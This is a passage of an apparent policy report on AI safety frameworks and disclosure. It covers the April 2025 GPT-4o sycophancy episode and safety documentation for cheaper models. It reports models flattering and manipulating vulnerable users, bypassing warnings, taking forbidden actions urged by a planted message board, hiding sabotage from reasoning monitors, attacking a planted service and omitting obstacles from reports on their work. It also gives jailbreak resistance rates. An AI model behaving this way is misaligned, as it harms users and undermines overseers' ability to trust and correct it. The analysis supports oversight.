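The governance column is the most relevant to who decides and what the public learns. It combines transparency towards outsiders with decision-making, internal oversight, auditing and culture, so it does not measure openness alone. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail a senior officer responsible for risk. Google DeepMind had the lowest governance score of the five, although it was the only one of the twelve to cover all four kinds of danger the researchers looked for, including harmful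 manipulation. The researchers criticised Google DeepMind for relying on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta explained how a disaster might unfold better than most, with worked scenarios for each catastrophic outcome, but also scored poorly on governance.

xAI's record shows how little a written promise can be worth. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, which xAI published that August, left the thresholds out.

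The overall scores are very low, partly because the researchers set a standard that no AI company has yet tried to meet. A more informative figure is the 54% that a hypothetical company would score if it adopted all the best practices found among the twelve. That is three times the median, and each of those practices is one that a company has already put in writing.

The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company that writes well can outscore a careful one that writes little. The researchers also do not judge whether a promised process is good, so a company can earn credit for setting a capability threshold that is far too high. Other rankings differ. For example, AI Lab Watch, which also considered model cards and research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati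 company that came third.

### A cheaper model that is good at programming

Suppose one of these companies releases a model called Plover at a fifth of its flagship's price. On a test of repairing software, Plover scores 70%, compared with 80% for the flagship and 55% for last year's best model. Like its predecessors, it handles text and images. Plover is in much the same position as GPT-4.1, and releases like it are common.

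Plover is outside the White House pledges because the flagship is more powerful overall, unless "current" in the pledges refers to 2023. It is probably outside the Seoul commitments too, since it does not match the most advanced models. All five companies signed those commitments, so Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could each release Plover without a report and still keep their Seoul promises. Their own frameworks can require more than the Seoul commitments, but not less.

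Under Anthropic's old rule, whether Plover needed a comprehensive assessment would have depended on which model had last received one. If it was the flagship, Plover would not have been notably more capable, and a preliminary assessment would have been enough. If it was last year's model, Plover might have crossed the fourfold threshold. In either case, six months of accumulated improvements could have triggered a comprehensive assessment.

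OpenAI first has to ask whether Plover could plausibly reach a threshold. It may well do so for cybersecurity, because skill at repairing software overlaps with skill at breaking into it. OpenAI then has to ask whether an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. If Plover runs behind the same filters and monitoring as the flagship, the company can reasonably conclude that the report does, and Plover falls outside the framework. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune Plover but not the flagship, the existing report may no longer address the risk, and the full process should apply. Even then, OpenAI has promised to publish only if it regards Plover as a major deployment.

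| Promise | Which models it covers | Who decides | What the company publishes | Does it cover Plover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | More powerful overall than the industry's best | The company | Safety evaluations, limitations, adversarial tests | No, unless "current" means 2023 |
| White House, September 2023 | More powerful overall than the company's own best | The company | The same | No, on the same condition |
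| Seoul, May 2024 (all five companies) | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | The company | How it carries out the commitments, with exceptions | Probably not |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced February 2026) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Anthropic, after a preliminary assessment | Its assessments, in summary | Depends on the model last assessed |
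| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no Safeguards Report addresses | Safety Advisory Group, if unclear | Results for "major deployments" | Depends on hacking ability and safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Those that meet the Californian or EU definition | OpenAI, applying the law | Details of its assessments at launch | Only if the legal definition fits |

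OpenAI might well publish something on Plover anyway, as it did for GPT-6.1 Terra. But customers cannot rely on this practice as they could on a promise, because the company can drop it without explanation.

### Should companies classify their own models?

Companies have a good claim to make the first judgement because they know the most about their models. Outsiders often have to estimate training compute, but the developer knows the real figure, the training data, the post-training and any alarming results during development. Developers can also respond to cases that a fixed legal threshold would miss. For example, OpenAI's framework covers internal agents and decisions to allow fine-tuning, which may not involve a large training run.

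Some of the tests are also expensive, and repeating a laboratory study on Plover has little point if the flagship has already been through it. Companies do not always choose the convenient answer, however. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its most serious cybersecurity rating, and under its policy, the company sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out.

That evidence is about how OpenAI rates models it has tested, but the problem with self-classification starts earlier, when a company decides whether a model needs a full evaluation. If it decides against one, it saves money and time and avoids finding out anything awkward. The company also writes the rules for this decision, and can interpret terms such as "major" and "plausible" as it likes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders. Employees can ask for a summary of test results,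 but OpenAI does not promise to tell the public when the group has ruled a model out of scope, or why.

Companies may also have a growing incentive to use vague wording. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, and legislators increasingly refer to these frameworks in their laws. It is much easier for outsiders to prove that a company broke a rule that says "fourfold" than one that says "significant". OpenAI has argued that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and it wants mandatory national rules based on capability.

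The argument from cost is also weaker for automated tests than for laboratory studies and outside testing. OpenAI designed its scalable evaluations to be automated because it was releasing models so often. Running them on Plover would cost far less than a deep dive, and without some such test nobody can know whether a deep dive is needed. Anthropic's old preliminary assessment worked on the same principle.

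A company can therefore reasonably be allowed to decide which models get its most expensive tests, provided it screens every significant release first. There is much less reason to let it keep that decision secret. OpenAI could publish a page stating that Plover scored below the warning level on the automated hacking tests and that it was relying on the flagship's Safeguards Report for the rest. This would reveal no dangerous information and would give outsiders claims to check.

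## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: harm from a change to an existing model

Eleven days after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the model's name and did not publish a new system card. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout ended. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, but the problem with this one was how the model talked to people.

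### The update and the rollback

OpenAI gave the fullest account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated 2 May. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The entry for 25 April in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* is a few sentences long and contains no safety results. It mentions better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI shared no new benchmarks because the improvements were hard to quantify.

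One user asked ChatGPT, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could endanger people's mental health.

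By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. In a short first post-mortem on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback.

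### What the tests and testers had shown

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch, and most of the results were encouraging.

| Check | What it covers | Signal before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, programming, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
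| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model's manner feels right | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Whether the model flatters or agrees too readily | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

The safety result comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the rest from OpenAI. The company tested only "potentially frontier models" for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and described its safety testing in system cards only for "big new launches".

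The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite its experts' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

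This case poses a problem for a duty to publish, because every formal result looked fine and a summary of the scores would have been reassuring. The useful information was that testers were uneasy and that OpenAI had no sycophancy test, and a company would disclose such facts only if the law required more than scores.

### How a change in reward can alter behaviour

When OpenAI post-trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, it scores each response with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

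Suppose a user asks whether to put her savings into a poor business idea. One possible reply is candid and the other flattering. Let the main reward signal score the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, and let the user-feedback signal score them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on user feedback, then

total reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × feedback score.

With *w* at 0.1, the candid reply scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63, but with *w* at 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply leads whenever *w* is above one third, and over many thousands of prompts this shifts the model's usual manner toward flattery. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI suspected this kind of mechanism. It thought that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, had together weakened the main signal that had kept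 sycophancy in check.

The model could have written either reply before the change, so becoming more flattering required no new ability. Flattery need not affect a model's score on a biology test, which measures whether its answers are correct, or on a hacking test, which measures whether its attacks work. Most refusal tests would not detect it either, because the user with the business idea has asked for nothing forbidden. To detect it, a tester has to give the model messages from a user who is wrong or unwell, and mark the model down for agreeing.

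### New rules and new tests

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but it has kept that promise unevenly. The release notes for the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant and the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant describe changes of tone in a few sentences and list no limitations, although the problem with the April 2025 update was a change of tone.

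In October 2025, OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It already tested for suicide and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the mental health test uses conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test checks for replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. An AI grader decides whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that comply.

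OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gives these scores. The Instant models are built for quick conversation, and the Thinking models reason for longer.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
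| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |

GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on both tests, and OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway. Early measurements from live use suggested slightly better performance on mental health and worse performance on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test but better in live use, the latter with high confidence. The offline tests are deliberately extreme and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so a score of 0.251 does not mean the August model mishandled three-quarters of ordinary conversations about mental health.

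The scores are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI gave the August version 0.507 for emotional reliance in its October addendum and 0.688 in its November addendum, apparently because it had revised the test. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the November addendum had "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contained. That addendum also has no score for sycophancy, even though OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 Instant as a more conversational model.

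The August result is evidence that system cards for flagships are not enough. GPT-5 was a flagship with a full card, but the card could not include these scores because OpenAI wrote the tests later and then ran them on the August version.

### Evidence of harm

There is no good evidence of how much harm the April update alone did, and it was fully live for only about three days. The late-March version that OpenAI restored is a poor baseline for comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March one. After the rollback, that version was again the default for hundreds of millions of people.

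The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Journalists looking for crises cannot establish how many would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier run a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may lead people to use ChatGPT heavily, so the study does not establish that heavy use caused these outcomes.

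OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 responses from different models in serious mental health situations. They found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The comparison suggests that GPT-4o could have handled such conversations better, but it does not measure injuries.

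In court filings, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies causing his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

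In another suit, a woman alleges that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). If she is right, the model harmed someone who was not using it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a claim that GPT-4o gave a 31-year-old engineer a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine. She died in February 2026, a day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

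In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that eight state attorneys general announced suits against the company in October 2026. Even if plaintiffs win, the verdicts may provide little evidence about the withdrawn update, because Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, before OpenAI released the update, and the engineer died ten months after the rollback.

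### Risk from use as well as ability

The case for a wider duty does not depend on those verdicts. The number of people a model harms depends roughly on how many users are in a dangerous situation, how often the model replies badly, and how often a bad reply leads to harm. Either a more capable model or a larger audience can make the harm worse.

OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. That October, it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but warned that such rare signs are hard to measure. If the same rate applied in April, about 350,000 users showed possible signs each week. An update that gave harmful replies to an additional 1% of them would affect another 3,500 people. At the same rate, a far more capable model with 5,000 users would have three or four users showing possible signs.

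A model's risk also depends on how people use it. OpenAI admitted that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. A model can therefore become riskier while its parameters stay the same, and neither a capability threshold nor a rule triggered by new releases would cover that change.

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that the thresholds exist to prevent catastrophes, and that consumer law and the courts can deal with chatbots that flatter people. That is a fair defence of the thresholds, but it does not justify publishing nothing about ordinary harms. A lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt, while published test results could help people avoid the harm.

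Another objection is that a report on every update would slow down improvements, including safety fixes. OpenAI's rollback was urgent, and delaying it for paperwork would have been foolish. But OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its addendum for GPT-5.1 is four pages long. Short reports on updates of that size look manageable, however burdensome it would be to report every minor adjustment. A law that requires a new report only after a "substantial modification", as California's does, would cover these major updates only if it counted changes in behaviour as well as ability.

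OpenAI also had no sycophancy results to publish in April, although tests for sycophancy existed. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presents another, which Thacker and a friend built within days of the update. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". Under a duty to publish, OpenAI would have had to admit that it had no such tests, and a duty to test could have required it to run one.

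Either duty might have saved only a few days with the withdrawn update, because users noticed its flattery almost at once. Publication would have been more useful for the March version, which was flattering too, but mildly enough that OpenAI restored that version to fix the problem. It then stayed in use for months.

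## Smaller and later models that approach the leaders

OpenAI defended not publishing safety test results for GPT-4.1 partly on the grounds that it had already tested a stronger model, o3. A company can make the same argument for almost any cheap version of a flagship model, and for any model released months after the leading ones. The argument depends on how much less capable the weaker model is and whether being less capable makes it safer.

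### Google's newest model was a Flash

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and did not publish a safety report until weeks later. It was Google's most capable model, so nobody thought it too weak to need one. Until the report came out, users knew as little about the model's safety tests as OpenAI's customers knew about GPT-4.1's. A duty to publish therefore needs a deadline and must cover versions that a company calls experimental.

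Google sells its Pro models as the more capable line and its Flash models as the faster, cheaper one. In 2026 it shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro while the Flash line reached version 3.8. Free Systems' catalogue has only two Google cards, for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (September). A rule covering only a company's top tier would have missed Google's newest model.

A developer can reasonably skip some tests of a small model by citing results for a larger one that is at least as capable. This is usually safe when the small model follows the large one within weeks. But a newer small model can beat an older large one, as GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.5 at programming, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came out about seven months after the Pro model in the catalogue. Google would need new scores for Flash to know whether the Pro model's February results still set an upper limit.

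### How OpenAI's Sol models caught up

Sol was the name of OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, but since September it has been the tier below Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, costs $0.10 and $0.50.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, it rated both High in cybersecurity but below Critical. Part of the evidence came from a test in which models try to exploit recently disclosed software flaws, which they are less likely to have seen in training. OpenAI reported that Sol succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts and Luna in none, compared with 31.5% for Astra. Sol scored 81.7% on a benchmark of older flaws, though OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. An outsider who saw only the 81.7% score would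 have had a very different idea of how far Sol was behind Astra.

GPT-6.2 Sol scored 50.5% in November, apparently on the same test, since Infobae's report on GPT-6.2 also gives 31.5% for the September flagship.

| Model | Released (2026) | Exploits of recent flaws | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 31.5% | Critical |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 5.5% | High |
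| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 0% | High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 53.5% | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 50.5% | Critical |

In about two months, the second tier went from far behind the flagship to well ahead of the flagship's earlier level. Anyone who used September's results to judge a later model with the same name would have been badly wrong.

GPT-6.1 Sol came between those two versions, at the end of September. OpenAI claimed it nearly matched Astra at programming, operating a computer and professional work, for a fifth of the price per token. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, it equalled Astra on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and came within 2.1 percentage points on a test of computer use. Astra still led on a benchmark of scientific work, with 68.1%, but cost $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol. These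 are OpenAI's own figures, and none of them measures hacking.

In October, OpenAI put a still cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in Critical, its most serious category for hacking, about eight weeks after it first put any model there. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that Terra costs half as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, and that OpenAI suggested using it to read invoices and type the details into accounting software. Terra solved only 50.3% of the problems on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra for the hardest programming.

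Several models can be above a capability threshold while differing a good deal in ability. A cheaper model can therefore be weaker than the flagship and still be above the threshold, so someone has to compare it with the threshold to know whether it is below. OpenAI did this for Terra and published an addendum about it.

### Weaker models do not reliably behave better

GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 but less cautious about misuse, and the Sol models show a similar pattern. Digital Trends reported failure rates for two of OpenAI's safety tests, one that puts a model under pressure while it operates a computer and one that measures how often a model tries to bypass a warning.

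| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in computer-use stress test | 2.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% |
| Attempts to get round a warning | 17.4% | 64.4% | 23.5% |

GPT-6 Sol was the least capable of the three and did far worse than the other two on both. In another test, models doing a browsing task could find a message board that urged them to take forbidden actions, such as disclosing private information. GPT-6 Sol took one of these actions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, and Astra took none in the runs in which it found the board.

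Jailbreak results followed the same pattern. OpenAI tested the models, again without its product filters, on a fixed set of prompts designed to defeat earlier versions. On the most severe biology prompts, Astra withheld harmful help 98.2% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna 73.0%. Luna therefore gave harmful help about 15 times as often as Astra (27.0% against 1.8%), but far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which withheld it only 10.3% of the time on the same prompts.

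The weaker models were safer in other respects. Monitoring a model's reasoning works less well if the model can control what that reasoning looks like. OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as in alternating capitals. For reasoning of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in 23.2%. GPT-6 Sol was also worse at hiding sabotage from a monitor that could see only its reasoning. In the updated version of the test with a vulnerable service planted nearby, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to attack the service in 19.7% of runs, compared with 59.6% for the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

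OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is further evidence against using ability as a proxy for behaviour. Internal tests found that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one day after that decision. OpenAI could know that the cheaper model was safer to release only because it had tested both.

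Models of the same size can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how two small models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, did on short factual questions without searching the web. They answered 24% and 22% correctly, but o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 75% of the questions and its successor to only 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half of them. Knowing that both were smaller than the flagship would not have helped a customer choose between them.

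According to the summary of the card that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. A customer moving from the September flagship to November's cheaper model would have reason to care about both changes.

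### Which releases had a system card

OpenAI now documents most of its smaller models, though in varying forms. The table covers its cheaper tiers, its Codex models for programming, and its Pro versions, which use extra computation to answer. Most entries come from OpenAI's deployment safety pages, but those for o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from a post on the forum LessWrong, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*.

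| Release | Date | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | Nothing at launch |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | No card |
| GPT-5 mini and nano versions | August 2025 | Appendix to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5 Pro setting | August 2025 | Statement in the GPT-5 card that the standard version's results apply |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Full card |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | No card |
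| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Full card |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | No card |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 card, with separate tests in some cases |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Joint card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, new versions | August 2026 | Separate update |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | Safety section in the launch announcement |
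| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Luna, new version | October 2026 | Addendum |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Joint card with GPT-6.2 Astra |

Model size explains little of the difference in documentation. GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI lists as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, got an appendix, while three of the most powerful products in the table got no card of their own.

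The Codex models show why a specialised product may need a full card. OpenAI covered GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking in a short addendum on 12 November 2025 and published a full card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, six days later. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as the most capable at cybersecurity that OpenAI had yet deployed, though still below the High threshold.

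That card also included a test designed for the product, which a card for a general chatbot would have had little reason to include. Codex models were more likely to try something destructive when they came across a user's edits, so OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting changes. It then measured whether the model left the user's work alone.

OpenAI also applied its safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity to a programming model before a general-purpose one. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, as the first general-purpose model with these safeguards, and credits the approach to GPT-5.3-Codex, released a month earlier. A publication duty limited to general-purpose flagships would have missed GPT-5.3-Codex and applied only a month later, to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

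### When one model's results can stand in for another's

The lack of separate safety results is hardest to defend for the Pro versions. GPT-5 Pro used the same underlying model as GPT-5 Thinking but ran more computation in parallel before answering. OpenAI therefore treated the standard version's safety results as "strong proxies" and did not repeat the tests. This is reasonable for many questions about refusals, because the trained parameters are identical.

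This argument is weaker for dangerous abilities. Suppose the standard version solves a difficult laboratory problem in 20% of attempts. A Pro version that made eight independent attempts and could always recognise a correct one would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Real systems gain less, since attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and models often misjudge their own answers. But companies add the extra computation to improve results, and customers pay for it on that basis.

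OpenAI tested the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for everyday safety at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for most use, and for dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find an upper limit. A Pro version can raise that limit. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI again called the standard model's results strong proxies for the Pro version's, but it tested the Pro version separately in some cases.

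The LessWrong post argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 with a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only. The post concluded that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had run safety tests on the Pro version. OpenAI may have tested it without publishing anything, so the lack of a card does not prove that it went untested. If OpenAI had been required to publish, a sentence or two would have settled whether it ran the tests.

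OpenAI gave a much better account of what it had skipped for GPT-6 Luna. It ran four biology tests that indicate whether a model may have reached the High threshold, and it published all the scores.

| Biology test | Level indicating High | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
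| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Luna passed the indicative level on two of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology even though it costs a hundredth as much as Astra. The 36.4% level on the last test is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates, according to the Codex-Max card. Because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four, OpenAI did not run the harder tests for the Critical threshold.

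OpenAI named the stronger model, gave scores for the new one and identified the tests it had omitted, so an outsider can follow its reasoning and disagree with it. This took a table and two sentences, which suggests that publishing the reason for relying on another model's results need not be a serious burden.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run or alter it. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two such models from Chinese developers were four to seven months behind the leaders on cyber tasks. It warned against drawing wider conclusions from the result. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by about four months.

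This kind of lag is the time between a leading model first reaching some level on a test and a trailing model matching it, so it depends on the test. A trailing model will look closer than it is if its developers trained it for a popular benchmark or if the benchmark's answers got into its training data. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on old software flaws and 5.5% on recent ones, which shows how large the difference can be. A lag of four months on a programming benchmark could be a year on some harder task, and a lag in cybersecurity is little evidence of the lag in biology.

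With that caution, a lag of four to seven months can be used to estimate when trailing models will catch up. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, so trailing models would reach that level between June and September. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, and the same lag would put downloadable models at that level between January and April 2027.

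Those later dates are extrapolations rather than forecasts, because nobody has shown that the lag measured on UK AISI's tasks also holds for the much harder work that defines Critical. The lag may also start before the announcement, since a company can have a model for months before publicly rating it. Still, the calculation gives regulators some idea of how much time they have. It also shows that lags can be longer between companies than within one, since OpenAI's Terra crossed the threshold only about eight weeks after Astra.

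Free Systems' catalogue includes cards for two Chinese models released in the June-to-September window, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July and DeepSeek V4-Pro in August. Their release dates are a good reason to want the relevant tests on each, though the dates alone do not establish that either model can do what GPT-5.3-Codex could.

A model card may not be enough to compare a developer's model with a rival's. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, compared 22 cards from different developers and found that some reported dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Even when two developers used the same benchmark, they often chose different tools, settings or subsets of the problems. To claim that its model adds no risk because a rival's is stronger, a developer would need results for both models from the same test under the same conditions. A duty to publish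 would not produce these results unless it also specified some common tests.

### How much risk does a weaker model add?

OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 also applies to other models that trail the leaders. A criminal who can already use a strong model gains nothing from a weaker one that is no cheaper and no easier to misuse. Europe's code of practice includes a version of this reasoning for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

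Testing GPT-6 Sol revealed no new biological danger. OpenAI ran four tests for the Critical threshold, and both Sol and Astra, the stronger model overall, were below the indicative level on all of them. Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on two, at 0.534 against 0.528 and 0.463 against 0.45. Differences that small may well be noise, but they show that a model that is weaker overall does not necessarily score lower on every test.

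Price is one reason the argument can fail. A cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money, which can outweigh a lower success rate per attempt. Suppose an attacker has $1,000, each attempt to break into a system uses a million output tokens, and the attacker can easily tell when an attempt has worked. At OpenAI's actual prices, $1,000 buys 20 attempts with GPT-6 Astra or 200 with GPT-6.1 Terra. If each attempt were independent and succeeded 3% of the time with Astra and 1% with Terra, the attacker would have a 46% chance of getting in with Astra and an 87% chance with Terra. These success rates are invented, and the calculation ignores OpenAI's safeguards.

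Safeguards can matter even more than price. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted security professionals. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that the new model completed 95% of a set of high-risk requests, such as bypassing a login, compared with 1.5% for the guarded version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI placed both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber in the same category, High but not Critical. Most of the gap comes from differences in how often the models refuse, so a weaker model with poor safeguards could help an attacker more than a stronger one that refuses.

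A company that hosts its own model can add filters, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. None of this works on a downloaded copy, because the user can switch off any filter that comes with it and fine-tune the model to refuse less. If a trailing open-weight model gains an ability that the leaders offer only behind strict controls, it may give many attackers their first unrestricted access to that ability. The stronger model's card would then be a poor guide to the open-weight model's risks, because much of it describes protections that the downloadable model doesn't have.

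## The European Union: reports to a regulator, with limited publication

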